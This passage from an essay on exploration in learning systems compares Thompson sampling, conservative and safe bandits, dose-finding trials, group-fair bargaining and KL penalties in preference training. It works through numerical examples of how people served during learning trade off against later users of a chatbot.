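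Counting only the final model doesn't avoid this problem, because simple regret relies on the same kind of judgment. Annotators may be worse judges than users in some respects, since they have to guess what the user needed. Deployment at least provides some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. In the games that Dong and colleagues used, the model was told whether a move had landed it in a hole, and a program that crashes produces an error message even if the user liked the model's response. Advice about a marriage or a pension lacks this check, because the outcome may take years to appear and will probably never be reported to the system.

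### Early users and later ones

The remaining objection is that early users still lose so that later users can gain, which the position was supposed to rule out. Thompson sampling reduces the loss, but 29% of users in the example still get the response that looks worse.

The reply is that refusing to explore can be worse for nearly everyone. Russo and colleagues simulated three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. A system that always picks the option with the highest estimated success rate may start with the 70% option and succeed twice. Its estimate for that option is then 75%, against 50% for the two it has never tried, so it picks the same option again. With more trials the estimate settles at 70%, which is still above 50%, so the system may never find the option that works 90% of the time. Language models are somewhat less prone to this because they choose their words partly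 at random and so give varying responses to the same prompt, but that variation isn't aimed at gathering the most useful information.

Any learner that has to do well whatever the true success rates are must do some exploration. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that such a learner's cumulative regret must keep growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Some later methods reach this limit when each trial ends in success or failure, according to the survey *Online Learning* (2018), and Russo and colleagues report proofs that Thompson sampling does too. If two responses succeed 90% and 80% of the time, a learner at this limit will, in the long run, show the worse response about 52 more times whenever the number of users grows tenfold, which means about 52 of the nine million users between the millionth and the ten-millionth.

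The early losses are more concentrated than the later gains. In the earlier example, one response had 3 successes in 4 trials and another had 1 in 2. Suppose the system shows the second response to each new user until it either fails once or succeeds three times in a row. Three successes have a 20% chance, and they would raise its estimated success rate to 71%, above the first response's 67%. The users who take part lose an expected 0.2 successes in total, and each later user gains an expected 0.0095, so the gains equal the losses after 21 later users. But the first participant bears 0.167 of that 0.2, more than seventeen times what any one later user gains.

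Someone who didn't know whether they would arrive first or five-hundredth would have good reason to accept this arrangement. So would someone who uses the system every day, since they would be an early user of some responses and a later user of many others. The arrangement is harder to justify to someone who comes once, in the first week, with a question that matters to them. The developer can truthfully tell them that the alternative was a system that might never improve, but that doesn't give them a better response. The developer could also ask first, and explore only with people who agree.

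Standard Thompson sampling also does not adjust for how many people are still to come. Russo and colleagues warn that it can do badly when time is short, because it keeps searching for slightly better options that nobody will have time to use. In the example, the last person served before the developer retires the system would still have a 29% chance of getting the response that looks worse, even though no later user could benefit.

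## The case for limiting what any person or group may lose

In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls objected to utilitarianism on the grounds that trading losses for gains makes sense within one life, but not in the same way across many. A person who gives up an evening to study benefits when they pass the exam, but a user harmed by bad advice gets nothing back when later users get better responses. On this view, a developer must first limit what any person or group can lose, and may look for the best total only within that limit.

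How much protection people get depends on whether the limit applies to a running total, to each response or to each group's share.

### A budget for bad responses

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new versions of its web page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point along the way. The company knows from long use what its current page earns. After every round t, the following must hold:

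total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

Here μ₀ is the average reward of the baseline, the current page, and α is the share of that reward the company is prepared to lose.

Suppose a chatbot's usual response is worth 0.8 and α is 0.1. The system must then average at least 0.72 per person. Each usual response adds 0.08 to a budget, and each worthless one removes 0.72. After 90 people have had the usual response, the budget is 7.2, which is enough for ten worthless responses. The total for the hundred people is then 72, the minimum allowed, so the system has given ten people nothing of value without ever breaking its limit.

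The limit also does not cap the number of people who receive worthless responses. After 900,000 usual responses, the system could give 100,000 worthless ones. It is allowed to serve more people badly as it improves. If it finds a response worth 0.9, each use adds 0.18 to the budget, so 80 good responses allow 20 worthless ones.

A sensible learner would not use up this allowance. Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, estimates the highest plausible value of each option from the evidence so far and picks the option with the highest estimate. It tries that option only if the lowest plausible budget remaining afterwards is not negative. Otherwise it uses the baseline. An option that keeps failing soon stops looking promising. This protection comes from the search for reward, and the limit adds nothing to it once the budget is large.

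The limit adds fairly little regret under Conservative UCB, and the addition becomes small relative to the rest as rounds accumulate. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid an addition of roughly this size in the worst case. A cruder method gives everyone the baseline until the budget could cover any likely losses, and only then starts learning. This makes the worst-case guarantee on regret worse by a factor of about 1/(αμ₀), or 12.5 in the example.

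A budget summed over everyone suits a company, which can offset earlier losses with later gains. But the ten people who got worthless responses don't benefit from the good ones the other ninety got. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) tightens the rule by applying it to the rewards actually received, whereas Wu and colleagues mostly use expected rewards. Losses from bad luck then count against the budget too, but the budget is still summed over everyone.

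### Limits on every response

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) requires the expected reward in every round to stay above a fixed threshold with high probability. The learner starts with a baseline whose expected reward is at least b₀, and the threshold b is set below b₀. Expected reward in any round may fall below b₀ by at most b₀ − b, and a smaller loss in one round does not permit a larger loss in another. With a baseline of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.72, nobody may get a response whose expected reward is more than 0.08 below the baseline, however well the system has served everyone else.

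Their main example is a trial of combined treatments, where the baseline is the best combination known so far. The algorithm explores by blending a safe option with a random one, and it keeps the random part small enough that the blend stays above the threshold even if that part is as bad as it can be. In their simulation, the baseline was worth 2.24, the threshold was 80% of that, and each exploratory choice was 22.4% random. As results came in, the algorithm could show that more options were safe and explore around better ones.

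Khezeli and Bitar compared their method with that of *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which limits only the running total. The 2016 method fell below the per-round threshold early in learning. Khezeli and Bitar's method stayed above it in all 250 runs, but its regret grew faster at first. With a suitable threshold, a method that meets the limit in every round also meets the limit on the running total, so the stricter rule protects the company at least as well.

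A doctor can blend treatments by prescribing a combination that is mostly the standard one, but it is not obvious that text can be blended this way. A chatbot could show the standard response to 78% of users and an experimental one to 22%. The average might meet the threshold, but the 22% would get the whole experimental response, so the limit would apply to the lottery that assigns responses and not to what each person receives.

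A limit on the average loss across people can also let one person lose everything. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), a network of agents, each with its own rewards, picks one shared action per round, and the limit applies to the agents' average reward. With ten agents, a baseline of 0.8 and an allowed loss of 10% (α = 0.1), the average must be at least 0.72. An action worth 0.8 to nine agents and nothing to the tenth averages exactly 0.72, so it is allowed. If each agent stood for a person, the same person could get nothing in every round.

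Even a strict limit on each person's loss applies only to the loss expected when the system makes its choice. A treatment with a good expected result can still injure the patient who takes it, and a guarantee that holds "with high probability" leaves some chance that the estimate was wrong. In Khezeli and Bitar's simulation, the permitted chance of a violation shrank each round so that the total over the whole of learning was no more than 10%.

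### Why the best option may stay out of reach

In some problems, options can't be blended but can be arranged so that neighbors are similar. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a few options known to be safe and gradually expands to nearby ones. As *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains, the original method requires a known limit on how fast the value can change between neighbors.

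Suppose the value of a setting changes by at most 0.05 from one setting to the next, and a setting is safe if its value is at least 0.72. Setting 0 has a value of at least 0.80, so setting 1 must have a value of at least 0.75 and is safe to try. Setting 2 might have a value of only 0.70, so the system can't try it yet. If tests show that setting 1 has a value of at least 0.79, setting 2 must have a value of at least 0.74 and is also safe to try. The system divides its trials between options that could extend the safe set and options that could be the best within it. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses this method to tune robots, and its system picks whichever of these options has the most uncertain performance.

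Now suppose setting 2 turns out to be worth exactly 0.74. Setting 3 might then be worth as little as 0.69, so the system goes no further, even if setting 3 is in fact worth 0.78 and setting 8 is worth 0.90. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that SafeOpt and its relatives are not guaranteed to reach a safe set that includes the best option. The paper's own algorithm has that guarantee, but it needs a larger and better-spread set of safe options to begin with. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) aims only for the best option reachable from the safe start.

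This caution leaves later users worse off. In the example, each of them gets at most 0.80 when 0.90 was possible. A defender of limits can reply that no later user loses more than 0.10, while an unlucky tester of an unproven setting might have lost everything. This reply is good when the baseline is decent for everyone, but much weaker when the baseline itself sometimes fails disastrously, because then keeping to it is not safe either.

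Safe exploration can also be slow. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) have the learner first pick at random from a small set of options that must be safe whatever the unknown values are, then choose optimistically among the options that the evidence shows to be safe. If the best safe option lies inside the limit by a known margin, regret grows roughly with √T over T rounds. If it lies exactly on the limit, or the learner doesn't know the margin, the bound they prove grows with T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the two rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. The length of the first phase varies with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin makes it about four times as long. Amani and colleagues left open whether another method could improve on the slower rate. They measure regret only against the best safe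 option, so it leaves out whatever people lose because a better option was off limits.

The assumption that neighboring actions have similar effects fits text poorly. Advice to take 5 milligrams of a drug and advice to take 50 differ by one character. A developer could measure similarity by likely effect instead of wording, but would then need to know much of what the system was supposed to learn.

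### Dose-finding in phase I trials

Doctors have long chosen drug doses on a scale where danger mostly rises with each step. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* (Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere, 2019) describes Phase I cancer trials, the first tests of a drug in people. Doctors choose among three to ten dose levels to find the maximum tolerated dose, which is the one whose chance of a harmful side effect is closest to a target, typically between 20% and 35%. They can't assign many patients at random across the doses, because high doses would expose some to severe toxicity and low doses would do nothing for others. Each patient's dose therefore depends on what happened to earlier patients.

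The traditional rule is known as 3+3. Three patients get a low dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and doctors move up only if all three avoid severe side effects. Once two patients at a dose have had severe side effects, the doctors stop going up and settle on a lower dose. If the chance of a severe side effect is p, they move past a dose with probability

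(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

| True chance of a severe side effect | Chance that doctors move to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule limits how many people can be harmed, which the conservative bandit does not do. At most four of the six patients at any dose can have a severe side effect. But the rule is imprecise. When a dose harms half of those who take it, the rule still moves on to a higher one about one time in six. It also stops nearly three times in ten at a dose that harms only a fifth, and later patients may then get a weaker drug than they could have tolerated.

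The continual reassessment method, which dates from 1990, uses the evidence more fully. Doctors start with an estimated curve that relates dose to the chance of a severe side effect. They update the whole curve after each patient or small group, so a result at one dose changes the estimates for the others. They then give the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. Doctors usually also start low and do not skip untried doses, in case the curve is wrong.

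Thompson sampling normally picks the option with the highest random draw. Aziz and colleagues adapt it to the same task by giving each patient the dose whose randomly drawn toxicity rate is closest to the target. If the target is 30% and the draws are 10%, 24% and 50%, the patient gets the dose that drew 24%. For the simplest version, in which each dose starts with its own uniform prior, they prove that the number of patients who get a wrong dose grows only with the logarithm of the total number of patients.

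That version, though, is equally likely to give the first patient any of the doses. With five doses, this patient has a one-in-five chance of getting the highest before anyone has tried the lowest, and the long-run guarantee does not help them. Aziz and colleagues also develop versions that assume toxicity rises with the dose, and in simulations their more elaborate versions typically did better than established designs. Even so, good average results do not protect the first patient the way a rule against skipping doses does.

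A limit can allow some harm, as the target of a 20–35% chance of a harmful side effect shows. Doctors accept that risk because the patients have a life-threatening disease and stronger doses are supposed to work better. Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no comparable reason to accept such a risk.

### Dividing losses between groups

A system can keep every person's loss under a limit and still do most of its exploring on one group. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, give an example with two groups and three options. Group A can use options 1 and 2, and group B can use options 1 and 3. Option 1 is the worst for both, but the system has to try it to find that out. In their simulation the three options are worth 0, 0.5 and 0.7, so a member of group A loses 0.5 by trying option 1, and a member of group B loses 0.7. To keep the total loss low, the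 system should do nearly all its exploring on group A, because that group's alternative is worse.

Baek and Farias prove that, in their basic model, any method that minimizes total regret in the long run leaves the group whose best option is the poorest no better off than if it had learned alone. The other groups benefit from that group's experience.

The remedy comes from a theory of bargaining that John Nash published in 1950. The first step is to calculate what each group would lose by learning on its own. The second is to choose the plan that maximizes the product of the groups' gains from learning together. If group A would lose 12 alone and group B would lose 8, each group's gain is the amount by which its loss under the joint plan falls below that figure.

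| | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss | A's gain | B's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 12 | 8 | 20 | | | |
| Shared burden | 8 | 5 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Lowest total | 11 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The rule picks the shared burden, although its total is higher by 1. Both plans would satisfy a simple limit that no group may do worse than it would alone. The product favors a plan in which both groups gain substantially, because it falls to zero if either group gains nothing.

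Baek and Farias applied this to records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a drug whose best dose varies up to tenfold between people. They labeled three racial groups A, B and C, and calculated each group's long-run regret divided by the logarithm of the number of rounds.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
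| Nash's rule | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

When total regret is minimized, group C gains very little from joint learning, while group B avoids nearly all of its losses. Nash's rule more than triples group C's gain and raises total regret by about 1%. Most of the added regret falls on group B, whose regret more than quadruples but is still about a third of what it would be if the group learned alone. These figures come from a calculation that uses the true best doses, so they describe the division a learner could approach after very many patients, not the result of a short trial.

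Fairness can greatly reduce the total gain from joint learning. When Baek and Farias generated random problems with 50 groups, Nash's rule typically reduced that gain by 1.5%. When they arranged the options so that one group could use all of them and each of the others only two, it typically reduced the gain by 52%.

The rule gives the same answer whatever unit each group's losses are measured in. This is useful because the scale of regret is a convention, but it also means the rule doesn't account for how serious the losses are. If group A's losses are injuries and group B's are minor delays, multiplying A's figures by a thousand doesn't change the answer. A developer who cares about injuries has to limit them separately.

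The bargain's starting point, which is what each side could get by walking away, is also open to question. Speakers of a small language can't walk away and train their own chatbot, so their loss from learning alone is hypothetical, and someone has to justify using it to decide what they are owed. The choice of groups matters too, because a fair share for patients over 70 as a group doesn't protect the one patient over 70 who gets most of the bad doses.

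### When another group's presence does harm

Joint learning doesn't always help everyone. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical system that directs drivers over one of two bridges without knowing which is faster. Of 10,000 drivers, 9,500 belong to a majority that can reach only the top bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, 475 can reach only the bottom bridge and 25 can reach both, so the system has a choice only for those 25.

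The algorithm in the example favors options it has little data on. With everyone in the system, it has data from thousands of trips over the top bridge, so it sends the 25 over the bottom one. If it served the minority alone, most of its data would come from the bottom bridge, and it would send the 25 over the top. The majority's presence therefore makes the 25 worse off when the top bridge is faster and better off when the bottom one is. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can come close to the better of these two results in every case, because the bridges are too similar to tell apart in the time available.

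That similarity also keeps the harm small. In the proof, the bridges differ by 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 drivers, so the 25 lose at most 0.25 in total. With a million drivers, nobody loses more than 0.001. The result shows that more data can hurt a group, but not that it hurts any member much.

Baek and Farias answer that the effect comes from making the bridges more alike as the number of drivers grows. If the difference between the bridges stays fixed and learning goes on long enough, the majority's presence can only help the minority. This is a fair answer for a system that runs for decades, but a chatbot that its developer replaces after a few months may be in use mostly during the early period, which the answer doesn't cover.

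Variety among users can nearly eliminate the problem. Raghavan and colleagues show that if the features of the available options vary a little at random from one user to the next, a system that always picks what looks best learns enough without deliberately exploring. It then serves the minority almost as well as any algorithm could, whether or not the majority is present. The drivers who can reach only one bridge lack this variety, and users whose requests always come in the same form may lack it too.

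### Limits when people only compare

Most of these methods need a numerical reward, and a percentage limit also needs a meaningful zero. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) still requires each choice to earn at least (1 − α) times the baseline's reward, which the learner knows. A system that learns from people's choices between two responses has no such number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference in value affects a choice, so adding 1 to every response's value has no observable effect, but it can change which responses meet the limit. Suppose α is 0.1 and the usual response is worth 0.8. A new response worth 0.7 misses the required 0.72. If 1 is added to both values, the new response is worth 1.7 and meets the requirement, which is now 1.62.

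A limit on the difference avoids this. If a response may be at most 0.2 worse than the usual one, people should pick it at least 45% of the time. Annotators could check this before any user saw the response. But a response would also win 45% of comparisons if it were exactly as good as the usual one for 90% of people and so bad for the other 10% that they never picked it. A limit on the average preference does not distinguish that response from one that is slightly clumsy for everybody.

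A developer can collect separate judgments of harm, train a second model to predict them, and rule out responses whose predicted harm is above a ceiling. The ceiling has to apply to each response, because many harmless responses can again keep the average low enough to allow a few terrible ones.

### The reference-model penalty

Developers who train language models on preferences commonly add a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually a copy of the model saved before this training began. Training then aims to maximize

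average score − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to each response. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much they differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The reference model looks like a baseline, and the penalty may look like a limit on how far users can fall below it.

The formula has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_ref × e^(score/β). Suppose the reference model gives a dangerous response once in 1,000 times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2 points above everything else. Its probability rises to about 5% if β is 0.5, and to about 96% if β is 0.2. A large enough scoring error can therefore outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

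In principle, every such penalty corresponds to a hard cap on the divergence. In the example, a β of 0.5 gives the same result as a cap of about 0.16. But a developer who sets β does not know beforehand which cap it corresponds to. Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie (2024) make the same point about trials in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials*. They design trials that treat as many patients as possible successfully while keeping, say, the rate of false findings below a fixed level. They argue that it is clear in advance which designs a constraint rules out, whereas the effect of a penalty is less clear.

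Even a hard cap on divergence would not directly limit what any person or group may lose. Divergence measures how much the probabilities of a model's responses have changed, and a harmless new greeting can change them as much as new advice to take a dangerous dose.

The penalty does guarantee a limit on how much more likely any response can become, provided that scores stay within a fixed range. If they all lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.5, the solution can't make any response more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the reference model gave a dangerous response once in 1,000 times, a million users could still receive up to 7,400 such responses instead of 1,000. The guarantee also assumes that training reaches the exact solution. Because the limit is relative to the reference model, it does little for people whom that model already served badly.

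### Harm that shows up late

A limit on loss is hard to enforce if nobody can see the loss in time. If a system gives a new kind of response to 100 people a minute and the first complaint arrives a day later, 144,000 people will have received it. If the response is advice about a pension, the first complaint could take years to arrive.

Delayed effects also complicate the mathematics. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers problems where a choice affects what happens several steps later. Returning to the baseline may not replenish the budget straight away, because the system may first have to recover from the situation its earlier choices created. Similarly, a chatbot that has given someone a false account of their illness can't undo it by giving an ordinary response next.

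A learner can sometimes stay within a limit on something it never observes. In the method of Amani and colleagues, the learner observes only the loss from each choice and uses a known formula linking loss to safety to determine whether the choice was safe. To apply this to a model that gives advice, a developer would need a formula linking a user's thumbs-up today to harm next year. Any simple formula would be unreliable because some users approve of flattery.

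The most practical reply is to limit the number of people exposed. Doctors in phase I trials watch patients for a set period before they raise the dose. A developer could likewise show a new kind of response to 300 people, find out what happened to them, and only then show it to more. This works even if no one can predict the harm, but someone has to follow up with the users, which developers can't do if they never learn who those users were.

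A developer also learns little about rare harms from a small group. If none of the 300 people is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 people with no harm among them. Keeping the first group small protects early users from a rare disaster, but a small group will probably not include the case that would have warned everyone else.

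A model could also explore only where the worst outcome is mild, for instance in the wording of recipes but not in advice about medicines. This limits possible harm without measuring actual harm. Sorting questions by risk will sometimes fail, since a question about a cake may come from someone with a nut allergy. People with serious questions also keep getting the old model's responses while recipes improve, although they may have the most to gain from better responses.

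A judgment that a response is safe can also go out of date. In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), as in SafeOpt, the safe set can grow but never shrink. This is reasonable for a machine whose behavior stays the same. But advice about a medicine can suddenly become dangerous if the manufacturer recalls the medicine. A chatbot's developer would therefore have to keep checking responses already judged safe and be able to withdraw them.

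## How much better treatment during learning costs the final choice

Defenders of all three positions assume that protecting people during learning makes the final model worse. If the loss is small, a developer can give people good responses throughout, and the choice between the positions hardly matters. If it is large, either the people served during learning or the later users must be served much worse. Theorists have proved that there is such a loss, but its size depends on the number of rounds, the number of options the learner has and what the developer wants from the result.

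### A lower bound on the final loss

Bubeck and colleagues consider a learner with at least three options, each of which succeeds at its own fixed rate. The rates all differ and none is 100%. The learner tries options for n rounds and then recommends one. Suppose that, whatever the success rates are, its expected cumulative regret stays below some constant times ε(n), a function of the number of rounds. Then, for some ordering of the options,

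expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D × ε(n))

Here Δ is the gap in success rate between the best option and the next best. D is a constant that depends on the success rates and the learner, but not on n. A smaller ε(n) is a stricter guarantee for the people served during learning, but it also raises the lower bound on the final loss.

Bubeck and colleagues prove only that at least one ordering of the same success rates causes the loss. The result can't hold for every ordering, because a learner that ignored the evidence and always recommended the first option on its list would be right whenever the best option came first.

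The proof uses a streak of bad luck in which the best option, which succeeds 60% of the time, fails on all of its first m tries. This happens with probability 0.4^m, and the learner then can't distinguish the option from one that never works. The guarantee of low regret must also hold for an option that never works, where every further try adds to the regret. The learner must therefore stop after, on average, at most a constant multiple of ε(n) tries. If it stops after five, the chance that the best option failed every time is about 1%, compared with practically zero after fifty.

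The worst option can also fail every time. The learner then has seen only failures from two options and has no evidence about which is better. In at least one of the two possible orderings, it recommends the best option no more than half the time, and each wrong recommendation loses at least Δ, so the average loss is at least Δ/2. Multiplying this by the chance that both streaks occur gives the bound.

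The best possible cumulative regret grows with the logarithm of n. Substituting ln n for ε(n) turns the bound into a multiple of n^(−D), so simple regret can fall no faster than polynomially. A learner that tries every option equally often and recommends the one with the best average does better in the long run, because its simple regret falls exponentially. The table compares an invented curve of each kind.

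| Rounds | Polynomial decline, 1/n | Exponential decline, e^(−n/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.000000002 |

### When low-regret methods still win

In the table, the exponential curve falls below the polynomial one only after about 650 rounds. Bubeck and colleagues likewise interpret their theorem as a result about large numbers of rounds only. With a moderate number of rounds, a method designed for low cumulative regret can also make the better final choice, typically when there are many options. If a learner has 1,000 rounds and 200 options, equal exploration tries each option five times, so most rounds go to options that already look poor. A low-regret method soon concentrates on the good ones.

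Their simulations, with 20 options, were too short for the long-run advantage of equal exploration to appear. By the time it does appear, simple regret is usually very small under either method, sometimes too small for a computer to represent accurately.

Low cumulative regret also guarantees a reasonable final choice. A learner can recommend an option at random, choosing each with probability equal to its share of the rounds. The expected simple regret is then exactly the expected cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds. If 10,000 users, one per round, lost a total of 200 units of reward, the recommendation would fall short of the best option by 0.02 units on average.

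The contrast between polynomial and exponential decline also depends on keeping the success rates fixed as the number of rounds, n, grows. In the worst case over all possible success rates, both methods' guarantees shrink roughly as 1/√n and differ only by a logarithmic factor.

A language model can give a practically unlimited number of responses to each prompt, so no developer can try them all equally often. The theorem proves that a conflict exists in principle, but it gives developers little reason to expect a large one.

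### Two treatments and 148 patients

Simulated clinical trials give actual figures. Statisticians usually want a trial to have high power (the chance of detecting a real difference between treatments) and few false positives (findings of a difference that doesn't exist).

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, simulated each design 10,000 times with 148 patients. The standard treatment succeeded 30% of the time and the new one 50%. They chose 148 patients so that equal allocation would have at least 80% power. They then repeated the simulations with both treatments at 30% to measure the false positive rate, which they aimed to hold at 5%.

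| Design | Patients on the better treatment | Successes | Power | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 50.1% | 59.2 | 80.9% | 5.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 68.5% | 64.9 | 79.5% | 6.6% |
| Gittins index | 86.2% | 70.2 | 36.4% | 5.3% |

If every patient had received the better treatment, there would have been 74 successes on average. Thompson sampling achieved more than a third of the possible improvement and lost only 1.4 percentage points of power. This comparison is slightly too favorable to Thompson sampling, because a test that produces more false positives also detects real differences more easily. A stricter test would have lowered both the false positive rate and the power.

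Villar and colleagues also used a weakened form of Thompson sampling. They raised each treatment's probability of being the best to an exponent that grew from near zero to one half during the trial, then rescaled the results to add up to one. A treatment with a 95% chance of being better would get 68% of patients halfway through and 81% at the end. The standard form would give it 95% at either point, so the small loss of statistical power in the table doesn't apply to that form.

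### The Gittins index

The rule in the table's last row comes from work that Gittins and Jones published in 1974. It gives each treatment a number, the Gittins index, and the next patient gets the treatment with the highest index. The index is based on a comparison with a hypothetical treatment whose success rate is already known. It is the known rate at which a doctor who wants as many successes as possible, but counts later ones slightly less, would be indifferent between the two treatments. Villar and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per patient, so a success 70 patients from now counts about half as much as one today.

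An untried treatment has an estimated success rate of 50% under a uniform prior, but its index is 0.87. The difference is the value of what doctors could learn from trying it. A treatment with 1 success in 3 trials has an estimated rate of 40% and an index of 0.673, while one with 5 successes in 10 trials has an estimated rate of 50% and an index of 0.650. Between these two, the next patient gets the treatment with 3 trials, which has a lower estimated rate but might turn out to be much better. As results accumulate, a treatment's index approaches its estimated success rate.

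No rule has a higher expected total of discounted successes than the Gittins index if patients never run out and doctors see each result before treating the next patient. A chatbot with thousands of simultaneous users can't meet the second condition. A related rule, the Whittle index, removes the first condition by accounting for how many patients remain. In a trial of 180 patients, an untried treatment has a Whittle index of 0.86 when 80 patients remain, 0.81 when 40 remain and 0.50 for the last patient, whose result can't help anyone treated later. Unlike Thompson sampling, the rule therefore doesn't keep exploring until the end. In the 148-patient trial, the Whittle index produced 70.7 successes, slightly more than the Gittins index, but its power was only 28.2%.

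### Choosing well without proving it

Under the Gittins rule, the better treatment was abandoned in only 0.35% of the simulated trials, but only 36.4% of the trials showed that it was better. On average, 129 patients received the new treatment and 19 the standard one. Nineteen patients are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and having many patients in the other group can't compensate for that.

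The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is about 0.079 with 74 patients in each group and about 0.114 with groups of 19 and 129. With the uneven split, the true difference of 0.2 is about 1.75 standard errors instead of 2.5, which would be enough to lower the power from about 81% to about 54%.

The rule bases each assignment on earlier outcomes, so after a run of failures it may never return to a treatment. If that treatment was merely unlucky, its recorded success rate stays too low. In the simulations, the standard treatment's recorded rate averaged 23% instead of the true 30%, which made the new treatment look more beneficial than it was.

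An outsider also can't take uneven allocation as proof that one treatment is better. When the two treatments were equally good, the Gittins rule often favored one by chance. The share of patients on either treatment had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points under the rule, compared with 4 under equal allocation.

If doctors only need to choose a treatment, however, the Gittins rule seems no worse than equal allocation here. By the same approximation, doctors who used equal allocation and then adopted the treatment with more successes would choose wrongly about 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.35% for the Gittins rule, though the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing. Under the Gittins rule, the trial does lose evidence that would convince a regulator or an initially skeptical doctor. A developer can probably do without such evidence when choosing between two styles of explanation,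 but needs it to show other people that a new model gives safer medical advice than the old one.

False positives are easier to correct. In *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, Smith and Villar (2017) found that adaptive rules could raise the false-positive rate when outcomes were measured on a continuous scale. They propose simulating the whole trial many times with no difference between the treatments, then using the results to set the threshold for a positive result.

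### Four treatments

The conflict can disappear with more options. Villar and colleagues also simulated trials with 423 patients and four treatments. The standard treatment and two new ones succeeded 30% of the time, and the third new one succeeded 50% of the time. A false positive here is a trial that wrongly declared at least one treatment better than the standard.

| Design | Successes | Power | False positives |
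|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 148.0 | 81.4% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 172.2 | 88.4% | 5.6% |
| Gittins index | 198.3 | 42.8% | 4.8% |
| Controlled Gittins | 182.1 | 92.5% | 3.4% |

Thompson sampling had 24 more successes than equal allocation and also more power. Equal allocation gave about 106 patients to each treatment, including the two new ones that were no better than the standard. Thompson sampling assigned many of those two groups' patients to the best treatment instead, which got about 224, and kept the standard group about the same size. Power rose because the trial had more evidence for comparing the best treatment with the standard.

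Villar and colleagues propose a controlled Gittins design, which reserves one patient in four for the standard treatment and assigns the rest by the Gittins index. It had the highest power of all, and 34 more successes than equal allocation. The Gittins rule's weakness as a source of evidence therefore came almost entirely from neglecting the standard treatment. But under the controlled design, about 106 patients get the standard treatment however badly it is doing.

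When patients are scarce, treating them better during the trial can again reduce statistical power. In a trial of 80 patients with success rates of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, equal allocation averaged 36.0 successes and Thompson sampling 38.3, but power fell from 30.0% to 24.6%. The controlled Gittins design again did better than equal allocation, with 38.3 successes and 34.9% power. None of these designs would usually have detected a better treatment, so a doctor who put the patients first would have given up little.

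A developer comparing many kinds of response is more like the researchers in the four-treatment trial than those in the two-treatment one. Some kinds will soon look poor, and showing them less often helps the people served and improves the final choice.

### The frontier between length and regret

The number of patients in these trials was fixed. In *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, Qin and Russo (2024) let the experimenter stop at any time and give one option to the rest of the population. They look for methods that keep both the length of the experiment and the population's total regret low, counting regret during the experiment and after it.

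Their main example is top-two Thompson sampling. The system runs ordinary Thompson sampling until it has drawn two different options, which they call the leader and the challenger. It then gives the next person the leader with probability β and the challenger otherwise. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the reference-model penalty.) If β is 1, the method is ordinary Thompson sampling. Lower values give more people the challenger, so the system gathers evidence against the alternatives sooner.

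Qin and Russo prove that, for a very large population and any β of at least one third, some method keeps the length to at most 1/(1 − β) times the shortest possible and total regret to at most 1/β times the lowest possible.

| β | Length, at most | Total regret, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the shortest | 2 times the lowest |
| 0.7 | 3.3 times | 1.43 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 1.11 times |
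| 0.99 | 100 times | 1.01 times |

These figures are upper limits. In the paper's example, with six options worth between 0 and 1 and a population of 100 million, a β somewhat below 1 made the experiment far shorter and hardly changed total regret. An experiment of comparable length cannot reach the lowest regret, because committing to one option always gives up the chance to correct a mistake.

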